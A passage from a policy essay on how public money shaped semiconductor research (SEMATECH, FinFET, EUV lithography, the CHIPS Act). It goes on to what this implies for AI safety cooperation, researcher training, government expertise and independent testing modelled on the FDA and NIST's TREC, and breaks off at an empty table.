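The armed forces were much worse at guessing which technology would solve their problem. A history published by NASA (2016) describes several of their attempts. Starting in 1950, the Navy spent almost $5 million on Project Tinkertoy, which developed machines to assemble circuits around vacuum tubes just as transistors were about to replace the tubes. The Army then spent $26 million on Micromodules, small stacks of wafers carrying separate components. The Army expected factories to be making a million a year by 1964, but by then the integrated circuit had overtaken them.

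Kilby invented his integrated circuit without government funding, although he knew that the military wanted smaller electronics. The prospect of a large military order, which Mowery compares to a prize, led his employer, Texas Instruments, to risk its own money. An MIT study quoted by Slomovic found that almost none of the major semiconductor inventions came directly from defence-sponsored projects.

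Public money helped companies learn to manufacture what they had invented. In 1956 the Army committed $14 million to improving transistor production at twelve companies. According to *The Impact of the Space Program*, the contracts covered thirty types of transistor and required production lines that could make about 3,000 of each type a month.

Geoffrey Dummer, an engineer at a British government radar laboratory, described the idea of an integrated circuit in 1952, six years before Kilby built one. His laboratory paid for a model in 1957, but the government wouldn't fund further development. Britain also had no buyer like NASA or the US Air Force. It differed from the United States in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

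Private customers would probably have adopted integrated circuits eventually, since they were buying more of them than the government by 1967. The government most likely sped up that adoption by some years. *The Impact of the Space Program* describes a study of more than a hundred technical developments, which similarly found that NASA mostly made advances happen sooner.

The government's influence faded as its share of the market fell, reaching 10% by 1978. In 1980 the Defense Department began a programme to develop very fast chips for military use, planning to spend just over $200 million over six years. The programme took ten years and nearly $900 million, and Mowery judges that it failed to meet its objectives. By then, chip makers could earn far more from computer companies than from the Pentagon.

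### Fourteen rivals in one consortium

By the mid-1980s Japanese companies were making more reliable chips than American ones. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, says in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003) that Japanese factories got 98% of their wafers to the end of the production line, compared with 80–90% in American factories, and that Japanese production workers were roughly twice as productive.

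Fourteen American chip makers responded in 1987 and 1988 by forming SEMATECH, a research consortium. The Defense Department saw the industry's decline as a possible threat to national security and agreed to pay half of the consortium's $200 million annual budget. Under the original plan, each member paid 1% of its chip sales, up to $15 million. Foreign companies couldn't join. The consortium turned away Japan's NEC, which had a factory in the United States (Flamm and Wang 2003, *SEMATECH Revisited*).

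SEMATECH was supposed to do precompetitive research, which rivals can share because it helps all of them without giving any one an advantage over the others. It first planned to improve its members' manufacturing by running two production lines, with memory chip designs from IBM and AT&T. This work wasn't precompetitive, because the members competed on their manufacturing methods and were unwilling to share them. Moore adds that the consortium could learn little about manufacturing without running a factory at full volume.

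SEMATECH turned instead to the companies that made chip-making equipment. Its members could all buy from these suppliers, so a better machine gave none of them an advantage. Many of the suppliers were small firms with a single product. SEMATECH got its members to agree on what a new machine should do, then helped suppliers pay to develop it and tested the result.

It also let rivals compare their performance without revealing much to each other. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act* describes "blind benchmarking", in which members submitted about 50 measures and saw everyone's results without names. One company discovered that it was paying more for electricity than any other member, and used the figures to negotiate a lower rate. About 220 of the 650 to 700 staff were engineers on loan from member companies, and they took what they learned back to those companies.

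The government made the change of direction possible by giving grants instead of contracts with fixed targets. DARPA, which oversaw the programme, had a seat on the board but no vote. DARPA had some doubts about the shift from long-term research to equipment but didn't stop it.

Not all of this worked. SEMATECH put $75 million into GCA, an American maker of the machines that print circuit patterns on wafers, and GCA closed anyway. Mowery notes that members didn't always buy the equipment they had helped develop.

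Federal funding had totaled about $850 million when it ended after fiscal 1996. Howell (2003), in *Competing Programs*, dates the end to May 1997. Moore recalls that the industry decided not to ask for more, which surprised people in Washington. The remaining members kept the consortium going with their own money and soon admitted foreign companies.

### What lower research spending means

American chip makers regained much of their market share in the 1990s. Moore thought SEMATECH had helped, and pointed out that Intel was paying more tax every quarter than the government had ever given the consortium. That comparison would show a good return on the government's money only if Intel's success depended on SEMATECH. Mowery attributes much of the recovery to the decline of Japanese chip makers and to new chip makers in South Korea and Taiwan that bought American equipment.

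In 1996 the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow published the best-known attempt to measure SEMATECH's effect, comparing the research spending of members and other companies between 1971 and 1993. Membership seemed to lower a company's research spending by 1–1.5% of its sales, or $10–15 million a year for a company with sales of $1 billion. Companies counted their SEMATECH fees as research spending, so moving money from their own laboratories to the consortium would not by itself have produced the fall.

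A fall in companies' research spending could be good or bad news. Suppose ten chip makers would each spend $10 million testing the same new machine. If SEMATECH tests it once for $10 million and shares the results with everyone, the industry saves $90 million by avoiding duplicate tests and loses no knowledge. Now suppose the ten had already agreed to split the cost of one test, and the government then offered to pay half. The companies would spend $5 million less, but nobody would learn anything more, because public money would have crowded out private spending.

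Irwin and Klenow thought their result was better explained by companies duplicating less of each other's research. They added that this gave the government no reason to subsidize the work, since companies already benefit from sharing costs. If they were right, SEMATECH may have been a good idea that the government should not have subsidized.

Flamm and Wang disagree with the reasoning. They point out that sharing can also make companies do more research of their own. Suppose two companies each need $60 million of preliminary research and $50 million of product research to earn $100 million. Neither would start, because each would lose $10 million. If they share the preliminary research and its cost, each spends $80 million and gains $20 million, so total research spending rises from nothing to $160 million. Flamm and Wang also note that research can be worth more to society than to the companies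 paying for it even when no knowledge leaks to competitors, as Arrow had argued.

They also found that Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of results, and that a mistake in units had made one estimate a hundred times too large. When all companies counted equally, the fall in spending was about 0.01% of sales. The 1.5% figure came from giving large companies more weight. Only six of the 71 companies in the sample were SEMATECH members, and 23 others neither made nor designed integrated circuits.

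Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five years of data. Most of their estimates still showed lower spending by members, but the size of the effect varied widely with the method and the choice of companies. When they used a method better suited to budgets that depend on the previous year's, they mostly couldn't distinguish the effect from zero.

Less duplication may not be an improvement. Williams and Khan (2021), in *A Brief History of Semiconductors*, argue that the military's second-source rule was valuable because it made companies duplicate one another's work, so more factories and engineers learned each new process and the industry could survive the failure of any one company. They also argue that American policy from the 1990s onward saved money by cutting this duplication but weakened the country's ability to make advanced chips.

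The best evidence that SEMATECH was useful is that its members kept paying after the subsidy ended, and paid more than before. This doesn't show whether they needed $850 million of public money first. Clark McFadden, a Washington lawyer who led the discussion in which Moore spoke, thought the consortium probably wouldn't have formed without the government, whose involvement made companies feel they couldn't risk being left out. If so, the public money mattered most at the beginning, before the members had worked together.

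### A transistor from Berkeley

Two later technologies, the FinFET transistor and extreme ultraviolet lithography, also began partly in publicly funded laboratories. They raise the question of who benefits from public research when companies anywhere in the world can use the results.

A transistor's gate turns the current on and off. In older designs, the gate sat on top of a flat channel. As engineers made the channel shorter, current began to leak underneath the gate even when the transistor was off. In the mid-1990s, DARPA asked researchers for a transistor about 25 nanometres long (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), roughly a tenth of the size then in production.

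Chenming Hu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, won a contract in 1997. They stood the transistor's channel on its edge like a fin and wrapped the gate around it, which gave the gate much better control of the current. The idea came partly from private industry, since Digh Hisamoto, a member of the team, had built a similar device at the Japanese company Hitachi in 1989.

Intel began mass production of its version in 2011, 14 years after the Berkeley contract. In between, companies had to work out how to make billions of nearly identical fins, and that work cost far more than the university's research.

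The Berkeley team published its results, and chip makers in several countries built on them. Hu spent three years as chief technology officer of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. American taxpayers therefore helped a foreign manufacturer, but also American companies such as Apple and Nvidia, which design chips for TSMC to make.

### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

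Lithography uses light to print a circuit's pattern on a wafer. The smallest feature that a machine can print is roughly:

*d* = *k* × *λ*/*NA*

Here *λ* is the wavelength of the light, *NA* measures how wide an angle of light the machine's optics can collect, and *k* depends on the printing process. With a *k* of 0.3, the best machines using deep ultraviolet light (a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an *NA* of 1.35) can print features of about 43 nanometres in one exposure. Extreme ultraviolet light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so with the same *k*, machines using it can print features of about 12 nanometres even with an *NA* of 0.33.

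Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Researchers in Japan, at Bell Laboratories and at American national laboratories had worked on the problem by the early 1990s. When federal funding for the American work ran out in 1996, Intel organised a group of chip makers that paid three national laboratories about $250 million to continue. That money also gave the companies the benefit of skills and equipment that taxpayers had funded over decades.

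The laboratories had a prototype by 2001. By then the United States had few companies that could turn it into a product, since GCA had closed despite SEMATECH's help. The group chose ASML, a Dutch company, as a partner, partly because officials in Washington didn't want to help the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the main American lithography company still in business.

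ASML then needed almost two more decades and more than €6 billion of research before its customers could use the machines for mass production. It is still the only company that sells them. TSMC and Samsung started using them several years before Intel, which had led the original effort.

Much of the profit therefore went to a Dutch company, ASML, and the early advantage went to chip makers in Asia. The United States kept some control because ASML makes the light source for its machines in San Diego and depends on other American technology. That gave Washington leverage when it pressed the Dutch government to keep the machines out of China.

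Neither technology gave the United States a lasting lead in making chips. Williams and Khan see this as the weakness of paying for research without also supporting production, because people learn to manufacture by manufacturing. The learning curve of the 1960s supports their point. But if the aim is better chips for everyone, both programmes succeeded, regardless of where the factories ended up.

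### The National Semiconductor Technology Center

Congress tried to support research and manufacturing together in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided $52 billion, about $11 billion of it for research. The main research project was to be the National Semiconductor Technology Center, which CSIS describes as a larger version of SEMATECH. The center would have a central facility, a network of regional ones, and joint projects for chip makers, suppliers and universities.

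The Commerce Department chose Natcast, a new non-profit, to run the centre. In August 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took back up to $7.4 billion intended for Natcast, arguing that the previous administration had set up the non-profit illegally. NIST took over the centre, and Natcast laid off most of its staff.

That December, the department offered up to $150 million of CHIPS research money to xLight, a start-up working on a new light source for extreme ultraviolet machines, in return for a stake in the company. The investment may turn out well, but funding one start-up is a different kind of policy from funding a research centre for the whole industry.

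SEMATECH's members put up half the money from the start, so they had a reason to keep it going and the means to do so. Natcast depended almost entirely on the government and had no comparable group of paying members when the government changed its mind.

### Whether AI needs a first buyer

In 1962, the entire market for integrated circuits was $4 million a year, or roughly $40 million in today's money, and the government was the only customer. Frontier AI companies already have a large private market, with customers spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI. Some AI companies still lose money, but investors have been willing to cover the losses.

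In the late 1950s the armed forces paid about twice as much as private customers for semiconductor devices, according to Slomovic. By contrast, in August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to US government agencies for $1. The companies wanted the government as a customer, but they didn't need its money to bring down their costs.

The Defense Department is a larger customer. In mid-2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Even at full value, the four contracts would total no more than a few per cent of a year's private spending on AI. As a buyer of AI, the government is therefore closer to its position in the chip market in 1980 than in 1962. The failure of its fast-chip programme is a reason not to expect it to have much influence over general-purpose models.

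Government orders may still matter for things that private customers don't ask for. A bank, for example, gains little when a developer protects its model from theft by a foreign intelligence service, because the harm from such a theft would fall mostly on other people. A government could create a market for highly secure data centres, or for AI chips that reveal tampering, by promising to buy enough of them to justify the development cost.

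The Minuteman order is a good model for this. The Air Force knew what weight and reliability it needed, and it let companies find the technology. Tinkertoy and Micromodule are examples of what can go wrong when the buyer also chooses the technology. A government could also ask for two suppliers of each secure system, which would spread the knowledge and keep the government from depending on one company.

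Ordering a trustworthy model in the same way would be much harder. The Air Force could count how often a circuit failed, but nobody has an equally reliable way to measure whether a model will follow its operators' wishes in untested situations. Without such a measure, a large order would reward whichever company was best at passing the available tests.

### What rival AI companies could share

AI companies are unlikely to share their methods for training models, for the same reason that SEMATECH's members wouldn't share their manufacturing methods. SEMATECH helped the industry's suppliers instead, but that approach is less useful in AI. Nvidia, AI companies' main chip supplier, is far richer than the small toolmakers of 1990 and can pay for its own research.

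Safety is a more promising subject for joint research. If one company's AI system caused a disaster, governments might restrict every company's systems, so rivals have some interest in each other's safety. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and about weaknesses in their models. OpenAI and Anthropic also ran safety tests on each other's models that year. The companies needed no federal subsidy for this work.

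Not all safety research is precompetitive, though. Customers prefer a model that reliably does what they ask, so a company that finds a better way to train one may keep the method secret. Methods for detecting dangerous behaviour, or for keeping thieves out of a data centre, should be easier to share.

Blind benchmarking could also be useful for AI companies. They could report how often their systems take forbidden actions, and each could see how it compared with the others without learning which results were whose. But anonymity would be weaker than at SEMATECH, which had 14 members at its height. With only four or five companies, each could often guess which rival had reported which result.

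Competition law is another obstacle. Moore recalls that before SEMATECH, chip makers were so afraid of breaking it that they talked openly about their work only at certain conferences. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced the risk for companies that register a joint research project, partly by limiting the damages they would owe if they lost a lawsuit. AI companies could register joint safety research under the same law, but it doesn't protect rivals who agree on what each will sell or when. An agreement to delay a risky model would therefore need some other legal basis.

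Money is the smallest obstacle to joint safety research, since SEMATECH's whole budget of $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of what companies spent on AI research in 2023. A government could probably help more by clarifying what the law allows and bringing the companies together, as the US government did in 1987, than by funding their research. It could also pay for university researchers to take part, so that the results reach people outside the member companies.

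### Chip research inside AI

Public research on chips already reaches AI companies through the hardware they buy. TSMC makes Nvidia's H100 with FinFET transistors and uses extreme ultraviolet machines for the chip's finest patterns. Public money also helped train the engineers who design such chips, partly through services that manufactured students' designs.

Secrecy is much less of a problem on this route. OpenAI can benefit from a better transistor without revealing anything about its models, and a university that buys the same chip benefits too. The largest gains still go to the companies that can afford the most chips, and a faster chip doesn't make the model running on it safer.

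Chip companies can now pay for much of this research themselves. They have the least reason to pay when a technology may not work and is more than a decade from a product, as Berkeley's fin-shaped transistor was in 1997.

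## Training researchers

The Berkeley contract that led to the FinFET also paid graduate students, some of whom later worked for chip makers. Trained researchers may be the most useful thing companies get from public research. Arora and colleagues found that companies patented more when more people earned relevant doctorates, but hardly responded to university papers.

Researcher training is harder to assess in AI than in older industries. Companies hire most new PhD graduates, own nearly all of the best equipment, and are now building AI systems that do some of a researcher's work.

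### What a research grant pays for

When a government agency gives a professor a grant, much of the money usually goes to graduate students. As research assistants, they get a salary, and often free tuition, for working on the professor's project. The grant may also buy the equipment they use. The students work on a problem that nobody has solved, and they have to decide which experiments to run and whether to believe the results.

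Papers convey little of this. They usually describe the experiment that worked, leave out the many that failed, and rarely explain how to tell a real discovery from a mistake in the code. People learn these things by working alongside someone who already knows them, and they take the skill with them when they change jobs.

The federal government supported 14% of American graduate students in computing and electrical engineering in 1985 and 20% in 1996, according to the National Research Council. These shares are low partly because they include master's students, many of whom pay their own way. The share was about 56% at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, which had some of the strongest departments. Over half of the country's research assistants in these fields had federal support.

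*Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) covers research grants in all fields at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017. On average, 80% of the grant money supporting each person came from the federal government and 13% from private sources.

Equipment can limit training as much as salaries do. In 1981 NSF began a programme to equip computer science departments, partly because people worried that the departments had too few computers to produce enough doctorates. It had spent $54 million by 1985. The number of doctorates grew from 19 in 1966, levelled off between 1976 and 1982, and passed 900 a year by 1995. The growth of the computer industry also attracted students, so the programme probably deserves only part of the credit.

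### Letting students make their own chips

In the 1970s a student could learn to design a chip but had little chance of making one. A factory needs a new set of masks, the plates that carry a circuit's pattern, for each production run. It also has to process whole wafers, each with room for far more than one student's circuit.

MOSIS, a service paid for by DARPA, solved this by putting many people's designs on the same wafer. It opened in January 1981 at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Students sent their designs over a computer network in a standard file format. The staff combined the designs, had a factory make the chips, and sent them back.

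If the masks and wafers for one run cost $65,000, 65 designs sharing the run would cost $1,000 each. A trial run in August 1980 carried 65 designs from eight organisations, according to a former staff member's blog post, *MOSIS in the 1980s* (2025). The USC Information Sciences Institute's *MOSIS 2.0 Revives a Legacy* reports that users often paid only a few hundred dollars.

By 1983 more than 40 universities were using the service, and designers got their chips back in 30 to 35 days. DARPA's *MOSIS Semiconductor Service* gives a range of four to ten weeks. Either turnaround was fast enough for a student to design a chip, test it and find its faults within one academic year. MOSIS made chips from 1,706 designs in the year to June 1985, according to MOSIS 2.0, the service's present-day successor, and from 12,201 over the whole decade. Those totals include designs from companies and government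 laboratories.

In the mid-1980s DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) agreed to pay for making chips that students designed in university courses. NSF renewed the agreement in 1989, but the funding ended in 1996. By then MOSIS, the service that arranged the chips' fabrication, had paying customers, and it let students use the spare space on those customers' wafers for free. In USC Viterbi's *MOSIS Free-Chips-for-Students Program Nears Quarter Century Mark* (2005), Piña, speaking for MOSIS, compared the service to a bus that leaves on time whether or not it is full.

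The main remaining cost was one or two weeks of staff time per run, spent answering students' questions. Paying customers needed little help. The students knew the theory of chip design but had never prepared a design for a factory, which people don't learn to do from papers.

These figures show that people used MOSIS heavily, but not how many students became chip designers because of it. Nobody seems to have compared students who used it with similar students who didn't. But a company had little reason to set up a service for beginners who might later work for its competitors. Once public money had built the service, adding students cost very little.

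### When private money replaces federal money

In 2004 the US government cut DARPA's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million. One reason it gave was that companies were paying for more university research. Babina and colleagues tested whether private money is a good replacement.

The team's records list everyone paid from a research grant, from professors to students. The team linked about 18,000 of these people to patents, biomedical papers and, where possible, tax records. It then looked for federal programmes in narrow fields whose funding fell by at least 40% in one year and later recovered. A temporary cut like this probably reflects politics more than a field running out of ideas. About 1,300 people had relied on one of the 61 programmes with such a cut. The team compared them, before and after the cut, with people whose programmes had never had one.

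| Outcome for each person | Average | Change after a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Federal research money | – | −28% |
| Private research money | – | +29%, in fields that receive any |
| All research money | – | −14% |
| Biomedical papers per year | 0.30 | −15% |
| Chance of a patent in a given year | 0.23% | roughly doubled |
| Chance of working at a brand-new high-tech firm in a given year | 0.23% | −80% |
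| Chance of working at a university | 50% | −30% |

Private money made up for only part of the loss. The papers that disappeared were mostly the more basic and more cited ones. The additional patents had fewer citations than usual, and companies were more likely to own them. When a company owned a patent from this research, that same company had funded the work in more than 40% of cases, compared with the 1.6% expected if ownership were random.

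Babina and colleagues think the contracts explain much of this. A company that pays for university research usually gets broad rights to the results, while a federal grant generally leaves researchers free to publish them or start a business. The fall in start-ups was largest among graduate students and postdocs (researchers in temporary jobs after a doctorate), who often take university research to market.

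The direction of the start-up and patent results is more reliable than their size. With an average chance of 0.23% a year, 1,300 people would produce about three start-up cases annually, and the margin of error around the 80% fall runs from a fall of about an eighth to a complete disappearance. The increase in patents could be anything from about a quarter to a tripling.

The fall in university employment matters most for training, because it suggests that even a temporary funding cut pushes people out of academic careers, leaving fewer to train the next generation. AI departments can probably find company money more easily than most, but the study gives little reason to expect that it will fund the same research or leave students as free to use the results.

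### Where new AI doctorates go

For fifty years, companies have hired a growing share of new computing PhDs. The figures in the table below come from the Taulbee survey, which covers North American computing departments each year. The 2025 figures are from the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, and the AI figures are from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

| New doctorates | Industry | Academia | Government |
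|---|---|---|---|
| All computing, 1975 | 29% | 57% | 5% |
| All computing, 1995 | 48% | 37% | 3% |
| All computing, 2025 | 62% | 32% | 3% |
| AI, 2022 | 77% | 22% | 1% |
| AI, 2024 | 65% | 33% | 2% |

The AI rows leave out people who were unemployed, self-employed or in other kinds of work. Including them lowers industry's share in 2024 to 63%. The numbers are small. That year, 288 people went to companies, 145 to universities and 9 to government.

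Stanford HAI argues that these figures are evidence against a "brain drain" from universities. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of new AI doctorates going into academic jobs nearly doubled, while the number going to companies hardly changed. But some of those academic jobs are temporary postdoctoral posts, and the trend may not have lasted. Across all computing, universities' share of new doctorates rose to 40% in 2024 and fell back to 33% in 2025, among departments that answered the survey every year.

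Few computing professors leave for companies. Of the computing faculty who left their jobs in 2025, 7.5% went to industry, according to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*. Most of the others retired or moved to another university. The typical department lost two people that year, so at these rates it would lose someone to a company about once every seven years.

That figure covers all of computing, so the rate could be much higher in AI. It would also miss professors who keep a university post while working part-time for a company. Companies may also draw more people away from academia before they become professors than after. Departments failed to fill about a fifth of the assistant professor jobs they advertised in 2025. Across posts of all kinds, the most common reason for a job going unfilled was that candidates had turned it down. Stanford HAI's *Expanding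 Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) puts the average computer science professor's salary at $113,000, compared with total pay of $335,000 for AI researchers at companies such as Meta.

Supplying companies with people who have doctorates is one of the main benefits of public training, but it becomes a problem if too few of them stay to teach. *Federal Research Investment and Innovation in Information Technology*, which supports federal funding and appeared in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, argues that a shortage of doctorates has already made it harder for universities to meet undergraduates' demand for computer science.

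### Fewer new students

American universities awarded a record number of computer science doctorates in 2025 but admitted fewer doctoral students. In the departments that answer the Computing Research Association's survey every year, the number starting a doctorate fell by 15%, to 1,446. The association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* expects this to mean fewer doctorates in the early 2030s.

The survey doesn't separate the effect of grant cuts from that of visa changes. The association lists visa and immigration problems among the likely causes of a much larger fall, about 26%, in the number of master's students, but gives no specific cause for the fall in new doctoral students. Lack of interest is unlikely to be the reason, because applications for doctoral places had risen sharply since 2022, especially from abroad. However, most students apply the winter before they start, so many of the 2025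 applicants would have applied before the new administration took office.

About 64% of the people who started a computer science doctorate in 2025 were foreign students, so visas matter a lot in this field. American employers benefit from their training. Of the people who earned computing doctorates at US universities that year and whose location was known, 93% took their first job in the United States. Departments had lost track of about 30% of their graduates, some of whom probably went abroad, but most foreign students evidently don't go home right after graduating.

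Grant cuts may also discourage people who have already started in research. The Association of American Universities, which represents research universities, describes a survey that asked young scientists what their plans were and what they had been six months earlier, before the administration began cutting research. The share who expected to stay in academia fell from 66% to 44%, and the share who expected to stay in the United States fell from 93% to 72%. These falls of around 20 percentage points are worrying, even though people may not remember their earlier plans accurately and fewer will leave than say they might.

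### Learning on small machines

Stanford HAI's 2024 brief concluded that no university in the world could build a frontier AI system. Princeton had announced plans to buy 300 H100 chips the same week Meta announced plans to buy 350,000. A student with a few chips can't practise keeping thousands of them working together for months, or deciding whether to stop a training run that has already cost $50 million, so people have to learn those skills at a company.

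Universities have taught people on simple equipment before. In the late 1990s, students using MOSIS were designing circuits such as four-bit arithmetic units, when ordinary commercial processors worked with 32 bits at a time. They still learned to turn an idea into a design, get it made and find out why it didn't work. Much of AI research can be taught the same way. A student can learn on a small model to design a fair comparison, find an error in the data, or notice that a promising result came from luck.

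The comparison is weaker for skills that require working with large models. A student who has only trained small models may not learn to judge which methods will still work in large ones, and downloading a large open model doesn't teach the student how to train one.

A service like MOSIS could fill part of this gap by running students' experiments together on a shared cluster. Suppose each of 50 students on a course needs 64 chips for 10 hours. A cluster of 1,000 chips could supply the total of 32,000 chip-hours in 32 hours. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost $1,280 per student. Students could then make mistakes that don't occur on four chips, though this wouldn't make them experts in frontier training.

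*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that universities should stop trying to compete at the frontier and concentrate on judging the quality of research, tracking where results come from and checking that others can reproduce them. This is sensible advice about what universities can do better than companies. But people learn to judge research largely by doing it, so a university that gave up on discovery would eventually have trouble training people to judge research well.

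### Whether companies can train people themselves

AI companies can afford to train researchers. If training one to doctoral level costs $500,000, training about 460 a year, the number in the AI figures above for 2024, would cost $230 million a year. That is about 0.4% of what companies spent on AI research in 2023.

Companies have less reason to pay for training researchers, because a trained person can leave. Suppose $500,000 of training makes a researcher worth an additional $800,000 to any AI company, but there is an even chance that the researcher will join a competitor as soon as the training ends. The company that pays for it can expect to gain only $400,000, so it hires someone who is already trained. If every company does the same, too few people get the training, even though it is worth more than it costs.

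Companies can reduce this problem by paying trainees less than their work is worth, and they do train people. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, run paid programmes in which people from other backgrounds spend several months on AI research. Employees also learn things about large models that no university could teach. But the programmes mostly build on mathematics, programming and research skills that people learned elsewhere, often with public support.

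Companies also choose what people learn. They have more reason to train someone to make models more capable than to train an independent critic or a future professor. People who learn inside a company may not be free to teach others the most useful parts of what they learned. So public money probably adds most when it funds training in general research skills and in fields that companies neglect, and least when it trains people to do what companies already do.

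Companies' willingness to hire new doctorates is only limited evidence that the training is useful, because doctoral programmes also select talented people, who might have done well without it. Arora and colleagues' result has the same limitation, since public money may attract talented people to a field as well as train them.

### When AI does the research

A doctorate takes about five years, so someone who starts in autumn 2027 will finish around 2032. Whether funding that doctorate is a good use of public money depends on what AI systems can do by then.

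In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced measurable failures in small models more than ideas from 28 experienced researchers had. This suggests that AI can replace some skilled research work, at least where a test scores every attempt, because an agent can try many methods and keep the best one. Students spend much of their time trying variations on a method, and employers may come to value that work much less.

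Deciding which research is worth doing may be harder to automate than running experiments. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton found that the best model was worse than experts at judging proposals for safety research. Experts can be wrong about which research will succeed, but a model that runs experiments well won't necessarily be good at choosing them.

If agents make experiments easier to run, people who can choose good ones become more valuable, because each choice directs more work. Agents would then complement experienced researchers but come closer to replacing beginners. This is a problem for training, because experienced researchers learned judgement by running experiments themselves as beginners. A company that can give routine work to an agent has less reason to hire beginners, and may have too few experts ten years later.

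That strengthens the case for public support of training, but it also means training should change. A student could direct a group of agents from the first year and spend more time deciding what to test and checking whether the results are true. Nobody knows yet whether people develop good judgement this way or need to do the routine work first. Universities could find out by comparing the two approaches, which would be cheap and useful research in itself.

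Before 2032, AI may learn to judge research well, and then much of this training would no longer be needed to make discoveries. A government could quickly stop funding new students if that happened. But if it stopped now and turned out to be wrong, it would need about five years to train new researchers.

### Experts for the government

Governments need their own researchers to decide which grants to fund, write standards, test AI systems and check what companies tell them. A government can't leave this work to the companies it is checking, or rely entirely on AI models those companies built. Much of the work is judging whether someone else's evidence is convincing.

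Few new researchers choose these jobs. Of the people who earned computing doctorates at US universities in 2025, 44 are known to have joined a government and 935 to have joined companies. These counts come from the Taulbee survey. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) puts the survey's average response rate at 73%, so the true numbers are higher, but the ratio is probably similar.

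The US government also lost many of its experts. In 2025, 14% of its employees with doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics left, according to a *Science* analysis reported in The Daily Beast's *US Government Hit by Exodus of STEM PhDs Under Trump*. At 14 research agencies, eleven left for every one who joined. Genetic Literacy Project's *10,000 scientists gone* (2026) reports that NSF lost a net 205 of its 517 employees with such doctorates between January and November.

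Training more people won't fix this if they all go to companies. The United States already pays for some students' cybersecurity degrees in return for a few years of government work, and it could do the same for AI. But formal layoffs caused relatively few of the 2025 departures, so the government also has to make its jobs attractive enough for people to stay once their required service ends.

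## Independent testing and measurement

A government that manages to keep its experts can assign many of them to independent testing, which means measuring the performance or safety of products they don't make or sell. Testing is probably the public role that carries over best to frontier AI, because examining a model costs far less than training one.

Independent testing involves three jobs that people often treat as one: inventing a way to measure what matters, running the tests, and deciding whether a product that does badly may be sold. For medicines, the US government mainly does the deciding. For search engines and face recognition, it invented measurements and ran tests but left the decisions to buyers.

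### How the FDA steers drug research

The FDA runs very few drug trials. Since 1962 American law has required a company to show in well-controlled studies that a new drug works, as well as that it is safe. Most of these studies assign patients to the drug at random, so a difference between them and the other patients probably comes from the drug. The company pays for the trials, and FDA scientists discuss the design with it before the main trials start, including what to measure and how many patients to enrol. They examine the data afterwards.

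The requirement is a kind of research policy, because a company has to find out whether a drug works before selling it. After 1962 the FDA also reviewed medicines already on sale. By 1984 it had judged 3,276 products and found 1,051 of them, nearly a third, ineffective. Companies had sold some of these for decades without having to check whether they worked.

Demanding evidence also has drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the 1962 law more than halved the number of new drugs, and that patients lost more from this than they gained from avoiding useless ones. New drugs became rarer in other countries too, so the law probably caused only part of the fall. But a regulator that asks for too much evidence delays good medicines, and the patients who would have benefited rarely know it.

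Drug companies pay most of the cost of the FDA's reviews. Congress authorised the fees in 1992, and the agency committed to goals for how quickly it would work, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*. *FDA User Fee Programs* (2025), by the advocacy group Alliance for Patient Access, puts the companies' share at about 75% in fiscal 2023. The FDA planned to collect about $1.3 billion in fees that year, so the reviews probably cost around $1.75 billion. Taxpayers would have paid around $440 million of that, or about a third of a cent for each dollar that drug companies and other chemical makers spent on research.

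The FDA doesn't lose money by refusing a drug, because the company pays for its application either way. This partly answers the common worry that an agency funded by companies will be too lenient with them. The industry still has some influence over the programme as a whole, because it negotiates the terms with the FDA every five years. The next agreements must reach Congress by 15 January 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*.

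Fees don't protect the agency from politics either. ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025) reports that the government eliminated 3,500 FDA jobs, nearly 20% of the workforce, and warns that the cuts could slow drug reviews even though companies pay for most of them.

### A fair contest for search engines

In the early 1990s, researchers had no good way to tell whether one search program was better than another. Teams tested their programs on small collections, and the largest in common use had about 12,000 documents. In 1992 NIST started a yearly contest called the Text REtrieval Conference, or TREC, with about 750,000 documents. DARPA had paid for the collection, and Donna Harman, a NIST researcher, persuaded the agency to let everyone use it.

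NIST gives every team the same documents and the same questions. Each team's program returns a ranked list of documents for each question, and judges decide which documents are relevant. Judging the whole collection for 50 questions would take 37.5 million decisions, so the judges look only at documents that at least one program ranked near the top. They start judging after the teams have submitted their lists, so nobody can adjust a program to fit the answers.

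The contest also needed a score. Suppose a collection contains three relevant documents and a program ranks them first, third and sixth. When it reaches each one, the share of documents so far that are relevant is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6. The program's "average precision" is the mean of those three numbers:

(1 + 0.67 + 0.5) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.72

A program that put all three at the top would score 1. Averaging over many questions gives a single number that anyone can reproduce.

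*Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) estimated the program's value. NIST and its partners spent $29 million (in 2009 dollars) on TREC between 1991 and 2009. The team asked researchers how much the contest's data, methods and papers had been worth to them, compared with a world in which no public agency had supported TREC.

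| 1991–2009, discounted at 7% a year | Benefits | Costs | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
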